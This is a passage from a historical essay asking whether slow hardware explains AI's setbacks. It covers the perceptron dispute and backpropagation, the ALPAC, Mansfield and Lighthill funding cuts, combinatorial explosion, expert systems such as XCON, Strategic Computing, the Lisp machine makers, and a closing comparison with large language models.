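A hidden unit therefore gets a large correction when it strongly influences outputs that were badly wrong. The backward calculation takes about as much work as the forward one. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, the method doesn't guarantee a solution, because training can stop at weights that no small change will improve.

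Several people arrived at the method or something close to it. Control engineers used similar mathematics in the 1950s and 1960s. *Historical Context and Timeline*, an online course chapter, lists a 1965 technique by Ivakhnenko and Lapa for training networks one layer at a time, and a 1967 proposal by Shun'ichi Amari for training multilayer networks by adjusting them in small steps that reduce error. Amari published in Japanese, and few Western researchers knew of his work. In 1970 the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure for calculating slopes by working backwards through a computation, but he did not apply it to neural networks.

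Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and got a discouraging response, and that his thesis committee later judged an application to multilayer perceptrons not substantial enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis used the method for political forecasting instead. Werbos had a stake in this account, but Minsky confirmed part of it. Minsky remembered that Werbos had the idea, and said he had thought it impractical because it learned slowly and would probably get stuck.

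David Parker and Yann le Cun each developed similar methods by 1985. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the version that spread. Rumelhart said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing it. Within a few years, the field had revived and backpropagation was its most widely used method.

### How the dispute closed

Some neural-network groups changed direction before *Perceptrons* appeared, which fits poorly with the many histories that give the book a leading part in the decline. Toosi and colleagues, for instance, write that Minsky's demonstration of single-layer limits contributed to cuts in neural-network funding worldwide. Widrow's group had moved to adaptive antennas and filters by about 1966, and SRI turned to a symbolic AI robot project around the same time, three years before the book was published. Its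 arguments were already circulating by then, however, and Minsky had been debating Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the proofs alone did not settle the dispute. Researchers read them as showing that further progress with neural networks was impossible. He attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own funding and authority and gained legitimacy from the defeat of neural networks. He quotes Papert, who admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and to believing that neural networks were wasting money and effort. Rosenblatt's naval sponsor made grants of around $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA (now DARPA) could give symbolic AI laboratories millions. By 1969 Rosenblatt was almost the only leader of a large early project still working on perceptrons,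 and he died in a sailing accident in 1971.

Papert later mocked the standard account of neural networks' decline as a romantic story with "fairytale resonances" in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website. But he conceded that AI researchers had used the book *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were universally bad, which it had not shown.

In his earlier thesis, Olazaran went further and argued that technical superiority cannot explain why a scientific dispute closes, because the participants decide what counts as superior by closing it. His interviews do not support so strong a claim. Widrow said his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train multilayer networks, and that if anything made him stop, it was this failure. The proof that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute exclusive or also holds regardless of who has the funding. The social account is much better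 at explaining why researchers extended a result about one layer to all neural networks, and why so few returned to the question in the 1970s.

Textbooks helped to keep neural networks out of mainstream AI. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three of them had written their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely adopted, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in learning and vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, saying that no attempt to start from a random network had met "with any degree of success". These books came too late to have caused the decline of the 1960s, but they taught a generation of students that neural networks were not worth reviving. Work on neural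 networks did continue, especially in Europe and Japan, but mostly in psychology, brain research and pattern recognition.

### Could the computers of 1970 have done it?

Papert wrote in 1988 that the new neural network demonstrations all ran on small computers and could have been done in 1970 "with ease". Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, since backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions. We can roughly check whether they were using the sizes and speeds of the 1980s networks.

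Some of the 1986 experiments were tiny. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on problems such as exclusive-or and imitating a shift register, a simple circuit that moves a row of bits along by one place. A network with two hidden units can learn exclusive-or with nine adjustable numbers, including thresholds. Even with Minsky's 100,000 repetitions, training would take only 900,000 weight updates, which a 1970 computer could do in minutes.

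NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, is a harder test. It had 309 units and 18,629 weights, and learned to choose the sound of each letter from the letters around it. According to *NETtalk artificial neural network*, an article on doc.surf, one training step took 0.275 seconds on the original computer, a Ridge 32. The speed the article lists for the VAX-11/780, a 1-MIPS machine, implies about 0.7 seconds per step. NETtalk reached 90% accuracy after five passes through a 20,000-word dictionary. At seven letters a word, that is 700,000 steps, or between five and six days on the VAX. The PDP-10s in AI laboratories around 1970 were somewhat slower, and at half the VAX's speed, a PDP-10 would have needed about 11 days.

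A laboratory could have trained NETtalk in 1970 if it had known the method, had a computer-readable dictionary that gave a sound for every letter, and been willing to give up a shared million-dollar machine for a week or two. Getting one successful run would have taken many trial runs, so the whole project might have occupied the machine for months. This would have been expensive but possible, and the result would have countered the claim that multilayer networks were sterile.

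Computers were too slow to train much larger networks. Training AlexNet (2012) would have taken a 1-MIPS computer about 15,000 years, even if every instruction had performed one of the required operations. The networks that later became commercially important therefore needed faster hardware, but slow hardware does not explain why researchers abandoned the small ones. Widrow, Rosen and Rosenblatt lacked a training method, and when Werbos offered one, he found little interest. Papert told Olazaran that anyone who had wanted to work on backpropagation in the 1960s or 1970s "wouldn't have gotten much funding", though he thought the small experiments were cheap enough to do without funding.

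## The funding cuts of 1966 to 1974

Symbolic AI prevailed in the dispute over the perceptron, but its sponsors soon began to question what their money was producing. Three episodes dominate accounts of the period: an American committee's verdict on machine translation in 1966, limits the US Congress placed on defence research from 1969, and a critical report on British AI that the mathematician James Lighthill finished in 1972. Wikipedia and other popular accounts describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", a period of sharply reduced funding and interest. Slow hardware can explain these cuts only if the disappointing projects would have succeeded on faster machines.

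### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s and early 1960s the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded research on machine translation into English, mainly of Russian scientific papers. In 1963 the NSF's director, acting for all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

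ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no program could produce a useful translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was likely to soon. Georgetown University's project still needed editors after eight years of work, and its edited translations cost more than ordinary human ones. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also doubted that the government needed the programs. One federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

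Slow computers did not hold machine translation back. The Air Force's translation machine processed about 7,600 Russian words an hour, while human translators at one Washington agency managed 2,400 words a day, or 5,000 if they dictated. The Air Force still took an average of 109 days to deliver a document, mainly because of editing, production and the queues between them. Running the same program on a faster computer would not have improved its bad English. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee that the field lacked basic knowledge. He had written elsewhere that the field had reached a "semantic barrier", because a program would have to understand a text to translate it adequately. If researchers ever found a way to make programs do this, he expected advances in computers to make it affordable.

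Pierce also thought that researchers had worked on too small a scale. In 1954 Georgetown and IBM had demonstrated a program that turned selected Russian sentences into readable English, but ten years later larger systems produced worse English from ordinary articles. Pierce concluded that the real difficulties appeared only with a large enough grammar, dictionary and body of text. This is some evidence that data was also a bottleneck, although he wanted the text to test linguists' theories, not to train a program.

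The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts American research spending nearer $12–13 million, since the committee's total included work abroad and probably a good deal of Air Force computer equipment. Either way, the agencies had spent an average of only $1–2 million a year. Some had already begun to withdraw. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, though it jumped again in 1964, and Georgetown received nothing after 1963.

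Hutchins still holds the report responsible for ending substantial American funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. The project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972, and the one at the University of Texas until 1975. The committee had wanted some research on language to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The agencies had been spending less than that on translation.

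### The limits on defence research

Section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Defense Department from spending that year's funds on research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Historians call this the Mansfield amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) attributed it to Senator William Fulbright and said it probably wouldn't end most of Harvard's defence grants. Mansfield said the department had spent $400 million in a year on research unrelated to its mission. According to Physics Today in February 1970, defence officials replied that this was the total for all relatively basic research, much of which had military uses.

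Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending, to find out what the department had done. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. The disqualified projects included Navy research on tooth decay and Army research in pure mathematics. They accounted for $8.8 million of that year's money, about 2% of the research budget. The eventual loss was larger, because the services would probably have kept funding many of these projects for years.

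The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the largest sponsor of AI, disqualified none of its projects. It even kept a $9.6 million plan to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, which the auditors thought might belong at the NSF. The amendment therefore cannot have immediately reduced ARPA's funding for AI. Its effect on the agency was more gradual. ARPA's director testified that he and his deputy had already begun steering projects towards military needs in 1967 and 1968, and that the amendment forced the agency to put each project's military purpose in writing.

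A further step came in 1973, when Congress explicitly prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). ARPA had previously supported well-connected laboratories without competitive review or any promise of specific results, but now it attached more conditions. Haigh attributes the change to fears, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university research. Those fears were unrelated to how well AI programs worked, so faster computers would not have eased them. Haigh does not say how much money AI lost.

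### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council (SRC) paid for most of the country's university research, and by 1971 it was receiving a growing number of applications to fund AI research. The University of Edinburgh, where Donald Michie ran Britain's most important AI laboratory, was pressing for a PDP-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used. Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, asked Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill was an expert on fluid flow who had never worked in AI. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and later claimed payment for 39 days' work.

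The council published his survey, with comments by four other scientists, in the volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill sorted AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** practical work such as recognising printed characters or inferring chemical structures.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models that psychologists and biologists could compare with experiments.
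- **B, building robots:** work on general abilities such as vision, language and common-sense problem solving, which was supposed to connect the other two.

Lighthill found respectable though disappointing progress in categories A and C, but little in B. Without B, he argued, AI was not a coherent field, and the council could fund A as engineering and C as biology. He made an exception for Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of blocks in English, but warned that "one swallow does not make a summer". John McCarthy replied that most AI researchers would lose intellectual contact with Lighthill as soon as they read his categories, because they saw themselves as studying intelligence in general.

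Lighthill's categories may have come from Michie, his main target. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field for the council in the 1960s, with two main areas and a bridge between them that he had marked with a question mark.

Agar also used Lighthill's private papers to reinterpret the report. He argues that the council gave Lighthill initial guidance, so the report was less independent than it appeared. He traces its criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. On this reading, Lighthill objected to category B largely because it had no outside user to set its problems and judge its results. Michie's department had, however, helped launch a company to sell its programming software, and Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew.

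Accounts differ on how much the council had decided in advance. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, described the report's purpose neutrally, as helping the council to judge requests for money. Haigh goes further than Agar's "steer", writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) follows Agar and adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs.

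The loss is hard to express in pounds. An overview attached to the online edition of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody attempted another major programme until 1982. That year Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie on the sidelines. But a review by Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in the same year recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the laboratory had lacked enough of both.

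### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical objection was that AI researchers had ignored the combinatorial explosion, the extremely rapid growth in the number of possibilities that a program must consider as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program is looking for a sequence of actions that solves a puzzle, and has b options at each step. The number of sequences of d steps is:

b × b × … × b = b^d

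With ten options there are 1,000 sequences of three steps and a million of six. A computer that can examine N sequences in the time available can therefore look ahead:

d = log N / log b

Making the computer 1,000 times faster multiplies N by 1,000, which adds only log 1,000 / log 10 = 3 steps when there are 10 options at each step. The table shows how this gain depends on the number of options.

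| Options at each step | Extra steps from a 1,000-fold faster machine | Extra steps from a million-fold faster machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Lighthill was especially concerned about programs that combine facts from a large store of knowledge. A hundred facts can form 161,700 groups of three, and a thousand facts can form about 166 million. A program that tests every group of three would therefore need a machine roughly 1,000 times faster to handle ten times as many facts in the same time. He reported that researchers in automatic theorem proving blamed this combinatorial explosion for "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

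This is a strong argument against the hardware explanation, at least for programs that search blindly. If AI researchers had received the whole 100,000-fold increase in computing power that Moravec thought they had missed, a blind search with ten options at each step could have looked only five steps further ahead.

A better search method can help more than faster hardware. Suppose a program has time to examine a million sequences, with ten options at each step. If a rule of thumb reliably picks out the three options worth considering, the program can look 12 steps ahead instead of six. Blind search would need a machine a million times faster to get that far. The rule also makes new hardware more useful, since a 1,000-fold speed-up now adds six steps instead of three. Lighthill noted that such rules, which he called heuristics, depended on human knowledge of the particular problem. General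 problem-solving programs had worked only when their programmers supplied a great deal of that knowledge.

Despite the combinatorial explosion, a larger machine can still help with AI problems where searching a few steps further makes a big difference, or where there is no such search. Finding the edges in a picture, for example, takes work roughly proportional to the number of points, so a computer 1,000 times faster can process 1,000 times as many pictures in the same time. Lighthill himself complained that robots needed a large amount of computer time to tell everyday objects apart, and he listed limited computer power among the reasons why researchers confined their robots to chessboards and table tops. Slow machines were therefore part of the problem in vision, although researchers also lacked methods that would work outside a tidy laboratory.

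Later theoretical work strengthened Lighthill's argument about search. In the 1970s researchers found that many central problems in planning, reasoning and game playing were NP-complete or harder, with no known method of avoiding explosive growth in computing time in the worst cases. Haigh writes that this dashed hopes of ingenious breakthroughs. These results count against both the idea that one general method was waiting to be found and the idea that the field only needed faster machines.

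### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh denies that AI as a whole went through a winter in the 1970s, and dates the real one to the late 1980s. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, having grown by about 23% a year through what should have been the worst period. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared increasingly often in English-language books during the 1970s, and that nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. In his lecture slides, he adds that publishers brought out AI textbooks and universities made AI part of the computer science curriculum.

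He thinks that historians have mistaken the troubles of a few elite laboratories for troubles across the whole field. Any slowdown in ARPA money would have hit MIT, Stanford and a handful of others hardest, and people from those places wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches. He also questions whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have caused an international collapse.

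Membership is a poor substitute for funding figures, however. Joining a society costs little, and SIGART's bulletin described part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. If total AI funding had stayed level from 1973 to 1978 while the number of researchers grew as fast as SIGART's membership, funding per researcher would have fallen by about 65%. Haigh gives no series of AI budgets that could rule this out. Moravec recalled that more and more groups were sharing modest budgets, which fits a growing field with less money for each laboratory.

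The available budget evidence is uneven. Hutchins makes a good case for a long winter in American machine translation. The case for Britain is weaker, because the overview of the Lighthill report describes a loss of confidence but gives no amounts. For American AI outside translation, the GAO's figures show no ARPA cancellations in the first review under the amendment, and they end before the changes of 1973. Haigh's evidence is therefore enough to reject a general collapse of interest in AI, but it does not show that funding held up.

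### Why sponsors could do so much damage

Research culture best explains when and where the cuts came. ALPAC judged machine translation by the government's need to read Russian documents, and Hutchins faults it for ignoring what businesses might need. Congress wanted to limit military influence on universities, and Flowers chose a reviewer who distrusted research that didn't address a practical problem. Different sponsors could have reviewed the same programs and kept funding them.

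The failures that gave sponsors grounds for the cuts came mainly from a lack of adequate methods. Much faster machines would not have removed Yngve's semantic barrier or Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. The evidence that inadequate hardware directly caused failures is convincing only in robot vision.

Expensive hardware did have an indirect effect. Haigh notes that early AI depended on large, costly computers and had few products to sell, so a few laboratories relied on even fewer government sponsors. Edinburgh, for example, could not simply buy the DEC-10 it wanted. Cheaper computers would have left researchers less exposed to one official's decision, though they would not have made the programs of 1973 intelligent.

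## The expert systems boom and its collapse

Lighthill had observed that problem-solving programs worked only when programmers gave them a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University made this reliance on knowledge the basis of expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow subject. Companies and governments began to spend heavily on these systems in the early 1980s, but the market had collapsed by the early 1990s.

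### How an expert system works

An expert system has three parts: a list of facts about the case in hand, a set of IF–THEN rules, and an inference engine, which decides which rule to apply next. Two simplified rules for assembling a computer show how they fit together:

1. IF the order contains a disk drive AND no controller to run it, THEN add a controller to the order.
2. IF a controller has no position AND a cabinet has a free slot of the right type, THEN put the controller in that slot.

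Suppose an order lists a disk drive and a cabinet with one free slot. Only the first rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. The second rule now applies, so the engine puts the controller in the slot. Neither rule applies after that, and the engine stops. Engineers don't have to program this sequence of steps, and in principle they can add a third rule without changing the first two.

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics, worked backward from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would support it. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) gives an example of such a rule: if a patient with serious burns has meningitis that may be bacterial, and the stained culture shows no organisms, there is "suggestive evidence" for one particular bacterium.

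The people who wrote the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, they interviewed a specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a capable professional.

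### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known commercial expert system, XCON, configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let buyers of its VAX machines choose from about 420 components, and a typical order had 90. Somebody had to check that the parts would work together, add any that were missing and draw diagrams for the technicians. DEC had already failed to automate the job with conventional programs when John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took it on in December 1978.

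McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), recalls that a few days of instruction and two manuals were enough to write a prototype of about 250 rules, which handled simple orders. DEC's specialists then pointed out mistakes in its output, and within five months it had about 750 rules. Handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. He could not have collected all this in the first interviews, because the specialists apparently recalled many of their rules only when they saw the program break them.

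DEC began using XCON regularly in January 1980. Histories usually give it 480 rules at first release, but McDermott (1980), in *R1*, counts 772, of which 480 concerned configuration. The rest held more general knowledge that the program needed to use those 480. DEC later said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

XCON avoided the combinatorial explosion that had troubled Lighthill. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, and at each step about three rules could plausibly come next. A program that tried every sequence would have to check 3^1,000 of them, a number with 478 digits. XCON's rules had such specific conditions that it could pick an acceptable step each time without having to go back, except when arranging the modules on one type of connector, where it sometimes had to try a few sequences.

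XCON's slowness was a nuisance to DEC but never the main obstacle. In late 1979 the program needed 2.5 minutes of computer time per order. That rose to 15 minutes in 1980, as orders became more complex, DEC asked for a second pass on incomplete ones, and the program moved from a PDP-10 to a slower VAX. DEC wanted less than two minutes. Timing studies indicated that rewriting the underlying rule software, which had been written in the programming language Lisp, would make XCON ten times faster on the same VAX, cutting the time to about 1.5 minutes.

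Keeping the rules correct was harder. In a formal test on 50 orders, six specialists had found only 12 mistakes, and DEC expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two fifths of these reports involved wrong or missing rules, and others came from errors in the component database, bad input or staff confusion. By the end of that year, DEC had a 12-person group maintaining the program. DEC also kept changing its products, and Wright (1993) cites the company's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year. Some estimates of XCON's size ran to 6,000 rules, far more than Feigenbaum's few hundred.

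Accounts differ on how easy it was to add rules to the program. McDermott calls the process straightforward. In a reader's comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, someone who helped transfer XCON to DEC describes new rules that sent the program into endless loops, which took hours to find. The comment was written from memory long afterwards, but McDermott's own history partly supports it. McDermott rewrote the program in 1980 because piecemeal additions had made it convoluted, and removed a third of the rules.

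By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings DEC claimed. XCON was worth maintaining for a company that sold large numbers of complicated machines. At the same rate of pay, a company that hoped to save $2 million a year would have lost money if it needed more than ten people to maintain its system.

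### Public money and the fear of Japan

In 1981 Japan's government, companies and universities began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to make AI practical by 1992. One goal was to let people use computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the American government invested massively in expert systems. Haigh calls his campaign hugely successful. Feigenbaum had co-founded three companies in the field, so the warning also served his commercial interests.

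The Japanese project fell short of its goals, and the feared Japanese lead in AI never appeared. Phillips summarises later explanations, including excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new type of research centre in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among the researchers, none of which involves a shortage of computing power.

Britain responded to Japan in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which combined government and industry money for knowledge-based systems, chip design, software engineering and speech technology. It ended the lean decade that had followed the Lighthill report. The programme produced fewer start-ups than American research did, which Phillips attributes to a business climate less friendly to them.

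American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which backed a project called Cyc. Doug Lenat, who led Cyc, wanted to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc accumulated 30 million rules but did not fulfill his plan. Haigh thinks this was partly because nobody could make so much knowledge consistent. A shortage of knowledge may have held AI back, but writing more of it by hand did not solve the problem.

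### Strategic Computing as a test of the hardware explanation

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, came close to an experiment on whether better hardware drives progress in AI. According to Haigh, DARPA assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, and it set out to improve the computers as well. Roland and Shiman put the extra spending at $1 billion over ten years in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew funding before they finished, and never gave them full access to its files.

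DARPA's managers drew the plan as a pyramid, with shared chipmaking facilities at the base, machine intelligence at the top, and microelectronics, new computer designs and AI software in between. To win over the armed services, the agency promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy.

The plan called for machines that could run 10 billion instructions a second. In May 1991 a parallel computer that Intel had developed under a DARPA contract reached 8.6 billion floating-point operations a second, a record at the time. The two measures are not identical, but the engineers had come close to the planned speed. The AI software had not kept up, and Roland and Shiman call software the programme's "weak link". Custom-built expert systems went into military and commercial products, but DARPA never got the general-purpose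 expert system it had expected in 1983. Vision research had made progress by 1990 but had not produced a breakthrough or a comprehensive system.

DARPA gave up on the land vehicle at the end of 1987. Its parallel computers and speech research survived, as did Mach, an operating system that at least 150 sites were using by 1990. In 1991 the agency split its computing office into a software office and a hardware office. The hardware office pursued faster scientific calculation and no longer tied its machines to the goal of machine intelligence. Later self-driving research built on Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, which had received some of the vehicle money.

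In *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), John Alic thinks calling the whole programme a failure would be misleading, because its goals kept changing and some results might take decades to appear. But he also reports that 90% of the computers built by Thinking Machines, the programme's showpiece supplier, went to federal agencies or defence contractors, as few commercial customers wanted them.

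For expert systems, the result counts against the hardware explanation, because computers became much faster and the existing methods did not become general. A defender of that explanation could reply that AI programs never received most of the extra speed. Roland and Shiman explain that parallel machines do many calculations at once, but most problems in symbolic AI had to be worked through one step at a time, and DARPA never worked out how to program its machines for them. This is an example of Hooker's point about ideas that do not suit the available hardware. A defender could also point out that 10 billion instructions a second was a ten-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

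The evidence on vision is weaker, because DARPA abandoned the vehicle more than three years before the fastest machines arrived. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. That may be true of self-driving vehicles, which had to process a stream of camera images, but it is less convincing for expert systems, since XCON had already run successfully on the computers of 1980.

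### The Lisp machine makers

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which labels each piece of data with its type. The labels make programs easy to change but slow on ordinary processors, and Lisp programs also needed a lot of memory. In 1974 researchers at MIT began building a computer designed for Lisp. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., started selling versions in the early 1980s, at first for $100,000 or more. Texas Instruments and Xerox followed. Phillips puts the market at $200 million in 1986 and Symbolics's share at 58%.

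These companies depended on staying ahead of ordinary computers. Suppose a special machine starts out k times as fast for the money. If general machines improve by a factor g each year and the special one by a factor s, the general machines catch up after t years:

t = log k / log(g/s)

Phillips uses the popular version of Moore's law, in which speed doubles every 18 months, or grows by about 59% a year. At that rate, a special machine's fivefold lead over general ones would last about three and a half years if it stood still, and about eight years if it improved by 30% a year. Makers of general workstations, such as Sun Microsystems, had many more customers to pay for their research. Tom Knight, who designed the original MIT machine, still thought the Symbolics computer was much better than Sun's, but it cost about twice as much.

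Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years and went bankrupt in 1993, by which time Xerox and Texas Instruments had left the market. Bad management and falling sales to government contributed. Symbolics had signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. Knight said the company "desperately needed better management" but doubted that this would have been enough.

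Hardware progress therefore helped to cause a bust, but only among hardware makers. Cheap workstations helped anyone who wanted to run an expert system. If expensive computers had been holding expert systems back, the use of these systems should have spread faster as Lisp machines disappeared. Haigh finds that the phrase "expert systems" was as common in books as "artificial intelligence" by the late 1980s, but that its use declined even faster than that of "artificial intelligence" during the 1990s.

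Some of the software companies could not take advantage of the cheaper machines at first because they had written their products in Lisp. Few corporate programmers knew the language, and connecting a Lisp program to a company's databases took extra work. Phillips writes that customers deployed very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s, and that suppliers who moved early to standard languages did better.

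The success of i2 Technologies fits the hardware explanation well. The company, founded in 1988, sold factory-planning software that Phillips classes as a modern expert system, and had revenues of $362 million in 1998. Its founder, Sanjiv Sidhu, said that earlier computers had lacked the power to work out how one change would affect a whole production process. But i2 also sold a finished product for a single industry, while many of the earlier companies had sold empty "shells", inference engines for which customers had to write the rules.

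### Why the market collapsed

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Yale professor Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who developed XCON) spoke of "deep unease" about excessive expectations. He described a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing collapsed, the Fifth Generation went nowhere, every start-up failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the stigma of AI. He said some people were calling this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

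The American boom ended much as McDermott had feared, but Haigh's claim that the apocalypse took place "just as described" is a little too strong. The four leading expert system companies all survived into the late 1990s, though in reduced or altered form. Haigh acknowledges that AI publications and funding kept rising in South Korea.

Haigh argues that the expert systems boom collapsed mainly because most companies could not build the skills needed to use the software. Firms that had bought it to replace scarce specialists had to hire new ones to maintain it, at wages that a shortage of AI experts had driven up. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. These also began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, went through impressive prototypes in university and company laboratories, and reached the market through start-ups.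 But their suppliers thrived, and one, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

This comparison covers only two products, but both had academic founders, ambitious claims and 1980s hardware, so none of these can by itself explain the difference in their outcomes. A database user could load records that the company already kept, whereas an expert system user had to extract knowledge from specialists who could not easily state it, then revise it whenever the business changed.

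The AI researcher Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that expert systems could not learn, lacked common sense and gave unreliable answers at the edge of their subject. Many also automated too small a part of a person's work. A program that diagnosed diseases did little for doctors' productivity because diagnosis takes up little of their time. Other software, including Oracle's databases, continued to use rule-processing.

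Hype explains the size of the collapse better than its cause. In 1986, forecasts of the AI market for 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, and actual revenue was around $400 million. Phillips warns that all such figures are rough. Customers who had bought because of the forecasts were bound to be disappointed, but a technology can survive exaggerated claims if it is useful enough, as databases did.

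Budget cuts also hurt suppliers that depended on government customers. DARPA began cutting its AI research in the late 1980s, and Phillips estimates that its money had made up a large part of the market. But the cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because expert systems did not recover after Barry Boehm, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1989, restored money that a predecessor had taken from AI. The cost of collecting and maintaining rules best explains why expert systems failed to spread, while cheaper general-purpose hardware explains much of the Lisp machine makers' decline.

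### Senator's comparison with large language models

Senator compares this episode with the boom in large language models and sees both as attempts to capture human knowledge. Engineers wrote the rules of expert systems by hand, whereas language models learn from text. Researchers took up the popular topic in both periods. The number of papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title rose from two at AAAI's 2023 conference to 264 in 2025. The AAAI conferences of the early 1980s had fewer than ten papers a year with "expert" in the title.

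Senator describes three ways a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, in which funding disappears because the technology cannot meet expectations, as happened with expert systems. The second is realism, in which enthusiasm subsides slowly and the technology becomes one tool among many. The third is "explosion", in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator hopes for realism and considers it the most likely.

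The parallel is weakest on updating knowledge, the problem that contributed most to the collapse of expert systems. A language model's makers can update its knowledge by training it on new text, and users can give it documents to read, so nobody has to interview a specialist and revise thousands of rules. Language models are also far more general, so the narrowness that Senator identifies in expert systems is a poor guide to the present. By December 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and language models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

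Language models are harder to maintain in one respect. When XCON made a mistake, an engineer could find the offending rule and rewrite it. A language model stores what it has learned in a vast number of numerical weights, which Senator describes as difficult if not impossible for people to examine. Senator also cites a 2025 finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, which recalls the expert systems that customers bought and never used. But a pilot may fail because of a poor choice of task or bad integration with the company's other software as much as because of a poor model.

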